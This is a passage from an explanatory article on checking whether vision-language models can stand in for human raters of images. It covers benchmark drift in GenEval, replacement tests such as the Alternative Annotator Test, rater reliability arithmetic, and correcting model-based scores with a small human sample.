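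Demographic groups are only a rough way to divide raters into pools. In Rastogi and colleagues' data, members of most broad groups agreed with each other hardly more than with outsiders, and the clearest exceptions were narrower groups, such as young Black raters. Publishing the spread of ratings for each image avoids having to guess the right groups in advance. The researchers who collected the photography contest votes in the LAION predictor's training data published the spread and found that photographs people disagreed about tended to be unconventional, but the predictor's training used only the averages.

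Each additional pool needs enough raters to give every image a stable average, so the cost grows with the number of pools. A researcher who can afford only one pool can state who its members were, how they were recruited and where they live, and limit the conclusions to viewers like them. On present evidence, persona prompts can't supply the ratings that other pools would have given.

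## Whether agreement carries over to other attributes and newer models

When a study finds that a VLM agrees with a chosen rater pool, the result covers only the attributes, images and scored models tested. Others then use the same VLM for a related attribute, or keep using it for years to score newer models. The VLM may not agree with raters in either case, and this is hard to predict from an overall agreement figure.

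### One correlation for ten kinds of stereotype

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily image generators draw social stereotypes. Each case has three prompts for one scene: a neutral one ("a mover helping with relocation"), one that adds the stereotypical attribute (a man) and one that adds its opposite (a woman). Two VLMs, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, rated every picture from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (an extreme one). To check these ratings, twelve student volunteers rated the 300 pictures from 100 random cases on the same scale, without knowing which prompt had produced each picture.

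Across all 300 pictures, the VLMs' ratings correlated with the volunteers' average ratings at 0.76 and 0.78. An appendix breaks these correlations down by type of stereotype.

| Type of stereotype | Pictures | One rater with another | Qwen3-VL with people | Gemma 4 with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, gender, profession, age | 228 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All other types | 72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
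| All pictures | 300 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The second row covers religion, nationality, social class, disability, sexual orientation and a set of race items from a different source. The raters agreed with one another nearly as well on these as on the first group, so noise in the human ratings can't explain the drop. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.97 in either row.

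A better explanation is that some of these attributes are hard to see. When Dai and colleagues asked a generator for both sides of a contrast in nationality, disability, social class or sexual orientation, a VLM recognised both sides in at most 12% of attempts. A VLM that can't recognise the attribute has to base its rating on other things in the picture. Both VLMs gave a 4 to a picture of a woman in an office hung with hunting trophies, apparently because they associated trophies with men, while people gave it 0.42.

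The drop is unlikely to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The second row covers only 24 cases, and the types could have been grouped differently, since another part of the paper counts religion among the attributes that pictures can show. The pooled figure is high largely because three-quarters of the sampled cases came from the four easier types. Citing 0.78 to justify VLM labels for religious stereotypes would mean relying on evidence about gender and jobs, which is a reason to sample human ratings by category.

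Agreement did not carry over to another VLM either. InternVL3, which was not used to build the benchmark, had a correlation of only 0.46 with people on the same 300 pictures. On a subset of the benchmark, Dai and colleagues also compared four ways of steering a generator away from stereotypes, using a score that also required the picture to fit its prompt. Three of the four improved the score with Qwen3-VL as the judge, but none did so significantly with InternVL3.

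### Streets, colours and memories

Mushkani (2025) found a similar split for street scenes, with most VLMs doing better on objective dimensions than on subjective ones. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, twelve Montreal residents described 100 street scenes on 30 dimensions, and seven VLMs filled in the same form. The VLMs' average scores, which count matching or overlapping answers, were 0.39 to 0.47 on the easiest dimensions, such as layout, vegetation and the presence of people, and near zero on sustainability and cultural elements.

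Some of that weakness comes from the human labels used as the reference. Each scene had one to three annotators, and where they could choose several labels, a label counted if half of them chose it, so with two annotators one person's choice was enough. The VLMs tended to match people better on dimensions where people agreed with one another, but high human agreement doesn't guarantee a match. Annotators agreed well about the economic activity in a scene, and the VLMs still matched them only moderately.

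*UrbanFeel* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a more favourable result with 20 VLMs. Most matched or beat people at judging whether a street looks safe, beautiful or lively, though on "wealthy" they averaged 10.1 points below people. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because *UrbanFeel* compared the VLMs with a second group of people who did not do very well. That group scored 66.6% on one of the three perception tasks, where guessing would score 51.0%, so a VLM could match it there without being very accurate.

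Most VLMs' judgements also shifted when He and colleagues told them that 100 street photographs came from one of six cities, regardless of the city shown. GPT-4o called the scenes wealthy less often when told they were in Paris or Milan. Agreement measured with prompts that omit place names may therefore not hold for a dataset whose prompts include them.

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared six VLMs with human observers on image quality. The study used ten scenes, each processed by seven methods that compress a very wide range of brightness for an ordinary screen. Twenty observers in a darkened room had compared the versions in pairs. The VLMs made the same comparisons, and the researchers correlated people's ranking of the seven methods with each VLM's.

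| VLM | Contrast | Colourfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.14 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.2 led on overall preference with 0.86, and the other five models scored between 0.54 and 0.64. A team that validated Claude only on colourfulness would have seen an excellent result and missed its problem with contrast. Checking Claude's consistency would not have revealed the problem either, since its answers changed between runs on at most about 2% of comparisons for any attribute.

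Each correlation covers only seven methods, so any single gap in the table could be chance. The disagreement rates between VLMs are more reliable because each is based on 210 pairs of images. GPT-5.2 and Gemini picked different images on 10% of pairs for contrast and 29% for colourfulness, so how well one VLM can stand in for another also depends on the attribute. Mehmood and colleagues found that agreement generally rose when the versions of a scene looked more distinct to people. A validation set full of obvious differences will therefore overstate how well a VLM labels subtle ones.

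Agreement varied most between attributes in *From Pixels to Feelings* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 VLMs on 120 images for each of four attributes. GPT-5's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.73 for how funny an image is, 0.66 for how pleasant the emotion in it is, and 0.12 for how memorable it is. No VLM exceeded 0.14 on memorability, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with 120 images. A specialised model reached 0.50, so the images contain some information about memorability, provided that model was not trained on them.

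Unlike scores for the other properties, memorability scores come from a memory game, which records which pictures players remembered rather than which ones they thought were memorable. People often mention in web captions and comments whether a picture is funny or sad, but they rarely mention which pictures they later recognised. A VLM is therefore unlikely to have learned this from text, although this explanation is a guess.

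The results for the fourth property, aesthetics, should be set aside. Chen and colleagues took its "ground truth" from a version of the LAION predictor, so their figures measure how closely VLMs agree with another model.

### GenEval, two years on

GenEval, from 2023, is a popular test of whether an image generator draws what a prompt asks for. It has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of two backpacks" or "a toothbrush above a bus". To score an image, an object detector trained on MSCOCO photographs finds and counts the objects, CLIP classifies their colours, and a program works out their relative positions from the detector's bounding boxes.

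The scorer's developers compared it with human judgement when they released it. It agreed with people on 83% of images from two generators and one image-search method, and on 91% of the images on which annotators were unanimous. Researchers then used it for two years to report progress, often gains of two or three points.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the human check on eight generators. They also tested six of them on prompts that a language model had rewritten to add detail. Three people judged each picture, making 23,226 annotations in all. The table shows the percentage of pictures accepted for the original prompts. The first four generators are successive versions of Stable Diffusion.

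| Generator | GenEval's scorer | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

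The scorer was within about 3 points of human ratings for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for the newest. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The scorer ranked Gemini third, six points behind Qwen-Image, while people ranked it first. People put Gemini ahead of Qwen-Image by only four pictures out of 553, so those two are level. They put it ahead of Bagel by about 30 pictures, which is unlikely to be chance, but the scorer ranked Bagel above Gemini.

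With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the last four generators in the table. GenEval had become too easy to distinguish between these generators, but the scorer's results obscured this because they ranged from 79.6% to 87.2%.

Two things produce a gap like this, and they have different consequences. Suppose a scorer wrongly rejects 20% of correct pictures and wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect ones, whichever generator made them. If people accept a share h of a generator's pictures, then

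gap = h − [0.8h + 0.2(1 − h)] = 0.4h − 0.2

The calculated gap is −3.0 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 2.6 for Stable Diffusion XL and 17.2 for Gemini. These are very close to the measured gaps, but the calculation is too high for four of the other five. Much of the drift could therefore have happened without the scorer getting worse at judging pictures. Its wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections cancelled out when about half the pictures were wrong, but once nearly all the pictures were right, almost all its errors were wrongful rejections.

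GenEval's scorer ranked the generators incorrectly because it made more mistakes on some generators' pictures than on others'. People accepted almost the same share of pictures from Gemini and Qwen-Image, but the scorer's figure was 17.7 points lower for one and 11.0 points lower for the other. Kamath and colleagues trace some of these mistakes to the detector's training photographs. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because toothbrushes in its training set, MSCOCO, are in bathrooms and things in the sky are often birds. Stable Diffusion 2.1 seldom drew the scene well enough for this mistake to affect its score.

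The lesson also applies to VLMs, because a VLM learned from the images of its time too, and researchers check it once against the output of the generators they have, then keep using it. Kamath and colleagues tested this directly with three versions of Qwen's VLM, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version graded pictures from all eight generators by answering whether the image shows the prompt. The researchers measured how often a correct picture got a higher score than an incorrect one (AUROC), which doesn't depend on how many pictures are correct. Each VLM did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones.

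### Scoring a prompt in parts

For their replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 harder prompts and a scoring method, Soft-TIFA, that asks a VLM about one small part of the prompt at a time. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven parts, and each gets its own question:

1. A template turns each part into a question with a known answer, such as "How many bicycles are in the image?" (four).
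2. The VLM looks at the picture, and the program records the probability P(aᵢ) that it gives to the correct answer aᵢ.
3. The program averages the N probabilities. The arithmetic mean, (1/N) Σ P(aᵢ), estimates the share of parts that the picture gets right. The geometric mean, (Π P(aᵢ))^(1/N), falls close to zero if any part is clearly wrong, so it serves as a score for the whole prompt.

In the worked example, Flux drew the wrong number of both bicycles and cows. The VLM gave almost no probability to the two correct counts and 0.99 to each of the other five answers. The seven probabilities have an arithmetic mean of 0.71 and a geometric mean of 0.01.

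With Qwen3-VL as the grader, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA had an AUROC of 94.5% against human verdicts, compared with 92.4% for the single question. With the oldest of the three VLMs, Soft-TIFA's AUROC was 1.5 points lower, at 93.0%, while the single question's was 5.4 points lower, at 87.0%. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human verdicts also fell less on generators newer than the VLM. Kamath and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar-looking picture may affect a VLM's answer about the number of bicycles less than its verdict on the whole scene, but they warn that Soft-TIFA may also drift over a longer period. With GPT-4o as the grader, the single question did slightly better than Soft-TIFA.

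Soft-TIFA's scores for whole prompts show early signs of a familiar problem, overstating progress. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 5.2, while people accepted 2.5% of its pictures. Gemini scored 44.6, while people accepted 31.0%. Soft-TIFA uses a geometric mean, which gives some credit for near misses, so its scores were never meant to match acceptance rates exactly. But reading the difference between the two scores as a difference in accuracy would put Gemini's improvement over Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 39.4 points instead of 28.5. Soft-TIFA still ranked the top three generators as people did and misplaced only Flux.

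For Flux, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, Soft-TIFA roughly tracked human scores on objects, attributes, counts and positions, but on verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over" it averaged 31.4, while people averaged 65.0. A generator that improved only at drawing actions would gain little in Soft-TIFA score.

### A better VLM, checked again

VLMs have improved since most of these studies, so the older figures may understate what current models can do. But the gains are uneven. In Chen and colleagues' tests, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised the correlation with human judgments from 0.57 to 0.73 for funniness, but left it at 0.66 for emotion and near zero for memorability.

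The best models of late 2026 still make mistakes on things that people see at once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

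Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so these rates don't describe ordinary photographs. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Such errors matter most for attributes that depend on a small detail. In ImagenWorld, the VLM did worse than a third annotator on only one criterion, visible flaws.

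The same problem arises when scoring new models. Dai and colleagues' volunteers rated pictures only from Qwen-Image, but the paper uses Qwen3-VL's scores to compare four generators, including OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2, which scored as the most stereotyped. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 ranked the same two generators highest, which is some reassurance, though InternVL3's ratings agreed poorly with people's. Dai and colleagues suggest that users of the benchmark have people rate a sample of pictures from at least one new generator.

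Kamath and colleagues advise using open VLMs, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one and leave old scores impossible to reproduce. But a fixed grader can lose agreement with human raters, as GenEval's detector did when it stayed the same while the pictures it graded changed. Replacing the grader with a newer one may restore agreement, but the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones, and the new grader needs its own human check, as any new model version does. Keeping the old grader also requires new human ratings for each new generation of scored models.

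## Testing whether a model can stand in for human raters

A researcher who has collected human ratings still has to decide whether the VLM agrees with them well enough, and there is no general threshold for this. A kappa of 0.6 would be poor for counting cars but very good for judging which photographs are interesting. Replacement tests avoid the need for a general threshold by comparing the VLM with a human rater on the same task.

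Comparing a model with human raters is fair only if both are scored against the same kind of label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined language-model judges on three benchmarks. The judges often seemed to match or beat people when scored against a label pooled from all the raters, which is an easier target because it is less noisy. Once the human raters had a matching baseline, they did better than the judges overall on all three.

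### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, hold out one human rater at a time and compare both the VLM's labels and that rater's labels with those of the remaining raters. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same images.

1. Hold out rater j. For each image, measure how closely the VLM's label matches the labels of the remaining raters, and how closely j's label does. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the typical distance from their ratings.
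2. Let Wᶠ be 1 if the VLM is at least as close as j, and 0 otherwise. Let Wʰ be 1 if j is at least as close as the VLM. A tie counts for both. The averages of Wᶠ and Wʰ over all n images are ρᶠ and ρʰ.
3. Test whether the VLM falls short of j by less than an allowance ε, which reflects its lower cost. The null hypothesis is ρᶠ ≤ ρʰ − ε. With d = Wʰ − Wᶠ for each image, d̄ its mean and s its standard deviation, the paired t-test uses t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n). If t is negative enough to reject the null hypothesis, the VLM wins against j.
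4. Repeat this for all m raters and correct for the number of tests. The correction sorts the p-values and compares the i-th smallest with (i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). The VLM wins up to the largest p-value that is within its limit.
5. Accept the VLM if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more.

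In an invented example, three crowd workers and a VLM label 100 street photographs as safe or unsafe. The workers all agree on 70 photographs, and the VLM's label differs from theirs on 10 of those. On the other 30, one worker disagrees with the other two. That worker is A on 15 photographs, B on 10 and C on 5, and the VLM's label matches the other two workers' label on 12, 8 and 3 of them, respectively. With yes/no labels and three raters, the VLM is closer to the other two workers than a held-out worker is only when it matches both of them and the held-out worker does not. The held-out worker is closer only when all three workers agree and the VLM differs. Every other photograph is a tie.

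| Held-out worker | VLM closer | Worker closer | Tie | p-value, ε = 0.10 | p-value, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 78 | 0.006 | under 0.001 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 82 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 87 | 0.20 | 0.013 |

The limits for three tests are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. With the allowance for crowd workers, the VLM wins only against A, so it fails. If the researcher had classed the same workers as skilled, the VLM would have won against all three. It would have won against C even though C was closer on 10 photographs and the VLM was closer on only 3, because a win means only that the VLM is not much worse than the rater.

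The allowance had a similar influence on real data. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, an allowance above 0.3 let nearly every model pass on nearly every dataset, and nearly every model failed with an allowance below 0.05.

In one of the ten datasets, students scored images of skin lesions on five features. With an allowance of 0.15, Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six students and GPT-4o against none. Every VLM passed on the colour features, but they struggled with shape features such as symmetry. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o date from 2024, and newer models may do better. Between 50 and 100 items were usually enough for the test with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1.

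The test is too easy to pass when one label dominates. In one set of text summaries, 89% received the top mark for factual consistency. A model that always gave the top mark would tie with the held-out rater on at least 89% of the summaries, and would pass. Abdullahu and Grabner's single photographs would cause the same problem, because the workers found nearly all of them interesting. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse frequency of its majority label. If 90 of 100 photographs are "interesting", each of those counts about 1.1 times and each of the other ten counts 10 times, so the two groups have equal weight.

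### When different people rate different images

The Alternative Annotator Test needs a small group of people who each label many of the same images, which crowdsourcing rarely provides. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of text, had 288 annotators rate ten pairs each, too few ratings per person for the share of annotators that the model beat to be informative.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a version that can be used without knowing who gave which rating. All three creators of the earlier test are among its authors. The new version checks whether a panel of raters still agrees about as well after the VLM replaces one of its members.

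1. From the N rated images, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each image, draw k human labels, normally three. Then make a copy of this panel in which the VLM's label replaces one of the human labels.
3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha across the images, once for the human panels (Rₕ) and once for the mixed panels (Rₘ).
4. Add an allowance to the difference between them: (Rₘ − Rₕ) + c (k_c / k)(1 − Rₕ). The default for c is 0.1, and k_c is 3, the panel size for which the researchers set that default.
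5. Repeat this several hundred times. The VLM passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

With panels of three, the allowance is a tenth of the disagreement among people. If people's alpha is 0.5, the mixed panel's can be as low as 0.45, but if people's alpha is 0.9, the mixed panel's can fall only to 0.89. Because two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the VLM, a 10% rise in the panel's disagreement allows the VLM to disagree with people about 15% more than they disagree with one another.

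The researchers ran simulations in which they knew whether the model was more or less accurate than the people. The new test passed 88% of the better models with 100 items and 98% with 200, and fewer than 5% of the worse models in either case. It also passed more of the better models than the older test did when both wrongly passed worse models at the same rate.

On 20 real datasets, five of them image datasets, 18 models passed in 35% of the model-dataset combinations with the default prompting method. The figure rose to 47% when each model used the best of up to five methods, but some of that rise comes from choosing the method after seeing the results. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed around 110 to pass.

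In the image dataset CIFAR-10H, people sorted small pictures into categories such as aeroplane and cat, and the correct answers are known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when labels can be checked against correct answers.

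Subjective attributes are harder to test because the test requires some agreement among people. Human agreement was only 0.12 on two of the image datasets and below 0.2 on most of the datasets that recorded preferences between generated outputs. The allowance is large when agreement is this low, and in the simulations a program that labelled at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which rules out some of the attributes for which researchers most want model labels.

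The test also can't detect errors that the VLM shares with the human raters, and a model can pass with the whole pool of raters but fail with part of it. On a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed with the whole pool. Only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed in the Latinx group. Some failures could be due to chance, since each model was tested on 13 groups, but the pooled test would not have revealed any of them.

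### One rater or a panel

Both tests compare a VLM with one typical rater, but the usual reference for a subjective attribute is the average of several. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad measured the difference in reliability between a single rating and an average in the three datasets they used to test personas. They define reliability as the expected agreement between two people who rate the same images or, for averages, between the averages of two separate groups of raters.

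| Dataset | Raters per image | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (PARA) | 26 | 0.470 | 0.958 |
| Photographs (EVA) | 34 | 0.223 | 0.906 |
| Paintings (LAPIS) | 23 | 0.188 | 0.839 |

The Spearman-Brown formula connects the last two columns. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

For PARA, r = 0.470 and k = 26 give 12.22 / 12.75, or 0.958. Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability:

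k = R (1 − r) / (r (1 − R))

Reaching 0.8, a common target, takes 5 raters per image for PARA (4.5 before rounding), 14 for EVA and 18 for the paintings. Reaching 0.9 takes 11, 32 and 39. The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent, so it doesn't account for a bias that the whole pool shares.

The same arithmetic shows how little a match with one rater can mean. A single rating correlates with the average of a very large pool at √r, which is only 0.43 for the paintings. A VLM could match a typical person on paintings and still explain less than a fifth of the variation in that average. If a VLM's correlation with the large-pool average is v, it is worth

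k = v² (1 − r) / (r (1 − v²))

raters. With a correlation of 0.7, a VLM is worth about one rater on PARA but about four on the paintings, because individual ratings of paintings are so much noisier.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) tested this directly, though on text. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the group's average better than those of 29 of the 36 human raters did. However, the average of just two randomly chosen people agreed with the rest of the group about as well as GPT-5 did. Adding more people improved the human average substantially, but averaging several model ratings brought only modest gains, probably because the models' errors were less independent than people's.

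### Gemini against held-out annotators

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) compares a VLM with held-out human raters on generated images. The benchmark breaks each prompt into specific requirements, such as an object's material or position, and Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether the image meets each one. Five annotators made the same yes/no decision on 1,200 cases, evenly divided among ten generators, without seeing which generator had made an image or what Gemini had decided.

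The researchers compared each annotator with the majority of the other four, and each VLM with the majority of all five.

| | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 94.8% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 0.21 |

The human figures leave out the 3% of judgements on which the other four annotators split evenly. Counting those as half right would lower one annotator's accuracy to about 93.5%, still well above Gemini's.

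Gemini would probably pass the Alternative Annotator Test but fail AltRA-Test. Its accuracy was about eight points below an annotator's, which is within the first test's allowance for skilled raters or experts, so with 1,200 cases it would very likely pass. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.74 on Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters). By the 15% rule above, AltRA-Test would therefore require Gemini's agreement with people to be at least about 0.70, but it was only 0.53 even with their majority. The gap is much larger in kappa than in accuracy because people judged the requirement met in about 83% of cases.

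Gemini's labels are therefore a poor substitute for an annotator's on individual pictures, but they ranked the ten generators well. Gemini's ordering had a rank correlation of 0.96 with people's, and both put the same three generators at the top in the same order. Even Qwen2.5-VL's labels gave a correlation of 0.90. The generators were easy to separate, because people's scores for them ran from 61% to 94%. A VLM that fails a replacement test can still rank models correctly when they differ this much. Passing the test also doesn't prevent a VLM from favouring a scored model that shares its errors.

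Wang and colleagues also estimated how few human judgements would give a dependable ranking. They repeatedly drew subsets of the 1,200 cases and compared the human ranking on each subset with the human ranking on the full set.

| Cases in the subset | Mean rank correlation | Middle 95% of subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.13 to 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| 400 | 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
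| 600 | 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

They recommend 600 to 800 cases for ten generators. With five annotators per case, that is 3,000 to 4,000 judgements, or 50 to 67 hours of work at a minute each. Each subset is part of the 1,200 cases it is compared with, which pushes the correlation towards 1 as the subset grows, so a ranking that also holds for new pictures probably needs more cases. For AltRA-Test, 100 items are often enough, but that would leave only ten pictures per generator.

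### A small validation study

Suppose a researcher wants to score ten vision models on how well they judge the apparent safety of streets, and plans to use a VLM's ratings of 5,000 photographs as the reference. A study of 300 photographs could test whether that is justified.

The researcher first writes down the question and the audience, for example "How safe would you feel walking here alone at night, from 1 to 5?", for adults who live in the city. People and the VLM should get the same question, unlike in Abdullahu and Grabner's experiment. The choice of audience can determine the result. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one language model's scores for 1,600 text summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers. Both groups' average ratings were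 reliable, so a reliability check would not have shown that the choice of group mattered.

Next, the researcher uses a separate set of perhaps 50 rated photographs to choose the VLM, prompt, scale and settings, and finalizes these choices before anyone rates the 300.

The 300 photographs should be sampled at random from each category in which the VLM might behave differently, such as 100 each from residential streets, shopping streets, and parks and underpasses. A sample of 100 is about enough for AltRA-Test. When a study covers several domains, Calderon and colleagues advise correcting for multiple testing and reporting how many domains the model passed in. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings in a category if a pilot shows that the VLM predicts human ratings poorly there. Any overall figure must then weight each category by its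 share of the 5,000.

All ten vision models should also label the 300 photographs, so that the researcher can score each model against both the human ratings and the VLM's. If one model's score rises much more than the others' under the VLM's ratings, that model probably shares the VLM's errors. With 300 photographs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so this check will reveal only large distortions. If the VLM were grading the models' outputs instead of labeling photographs, the sample would need an equal number of outputs from every scored model, as in UniGenBench++, which had 120 from each.

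The number of raters needed depends on how much people disagree, which the researcher can estimate by having ten people rate 30 photographs. If the reliability of one rating were 0.22, as for the EVA photographs, the average of five raters would have a reliability of 0.59, and 14 raters would be needed to reach 0.8. For 300 photographs, five raters each means 1,500 ratings, or a little over six hours of work at 15 seconds per rating, and 14 raters each means 4,200 ratings, or 17.5 hours. With five raters, even a perfect VLM would have a correlation of only about 0.77 (√0.59) with the panel's average, so the researcher should divide the observed correlation by 0.77 before judging it. If the only goal were to rank models, the same number of ratings would give a more reliable ranking if spread over more photographs with fewer raters each, but both replacement tests need at least three raters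 per photograph.

The raters work independently and see the photographs in random order. They never see the VLM's ratings, because people who see a model's suggestions tend to adopt them.

The researcher also sets the pass mark before collecting the ratings, since a different allowance can reverse the result, as it did in the example with three crowd workers. For this study, the pass mark could have four parts:

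- People's agreement with one another is at least 0.2 in every category.
- The VLM passes AltRA-Test in every category with the default allowance.
- The VLM's ratings are worth at least five raters.
- The best vision model on the human ratings is also the best on the VLM's, or within a stated margin of it.

The third part matters because a VLM could pass the second and still be worth only one rater. At a single-rating reliability of 0.22, a VLM worth five raters has a corrected correlation of about 0.77 with the average viewer. The researcher should also decide in advance what to do if the VLM fails in one category, such as having people rate all the photographs in that category.

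Evaluators need to repeat the study for each new generation of scored models because of benchmark drift. They can reuse the human ratings of the 300 photographs to test a new VLM, as long as nobody has tuned its prompt to them. Testing a VLM that grades outputs requires new human ratings each time.

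## Correcting model-based scores with a small human sample

A VLM that fails a replacement test can still supply most of the labels for a benchmark, because researchers can use the human ratings from the test to measure its errors and adjust the scores. One method measures how often the VLM wrongly passes or rejects an output and uses those rates to estimate the true score. Another adds the average gap between human and model labels to the average model label. Both methods correct only the average, not individual labels, so they don't help someone who wants to filter a photo collection.

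### Working backwards from error rates

Rogan and Gladen published the first method in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a VLM marks each picture from an image generator as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct pictures that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect pictures that it rejects. If a share θ of the pictures is really correct, the VLM passes a share

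p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the VLM passes 70% of the pictures from each of two generators. On generator A's pictures, it has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so A's true score is 0.4 / 0.6, or 66.7%. On generator B's pictures, its sensitivity is also 0.9 but its specificity is 0.5, so B's true score is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. A researcher who measured the error rates on A's pictures and applied them to both generators would report 66.7% for both. Generators with the same raw score always get the same corrected score if they are corrected with the same error rates, so the human labels have to cover pictures from each generator.

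*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) found differences of this kind between two ways of getting a correct picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first is to draw 16 pictures and let a VLM pick the best. The second is to draw one picture from a version trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded pictures that passed an automatic checker. People judged one picture from each method for 398 prompts, and a second VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged the same pictures. The two corrected rows in the table can be calculated from the other numbers.

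| | Best of 16 | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures the VLM passed | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Correct pictures the VLM passed | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Incorrect pictures the VLM passed | 34.7% | 18.8% |
| Score corrected with separate error rates | 70.3% | 75.9% |
| Score corrected with pooled error rates | 73.4% | 72.7% |
| Pictures people passed | 70.4% | 75.9% |

The VLM scored best-of-16 half a point above the other method, while people scored it 5.5 points below. A VLM had already chosen each best-of-16 picture, so the incorrect ones tended to contain errors that VLMs miss. Correcting each method's score with its own error rates reproduces the human scores, but this is guaranteed when the rates come from the same pictures. Correcting both scores with error rates pooled across the two methods makes one score more accurate and the other less accurate, and still leaves best-of-16 ahead.

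Using the same grader error rates to correct every model's scores can also make a comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind. Correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

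The cause is the division by q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. In mathematics, where J did not clearly differ between the models, shared rates still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points when the two were almost level.

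### The price of the correction

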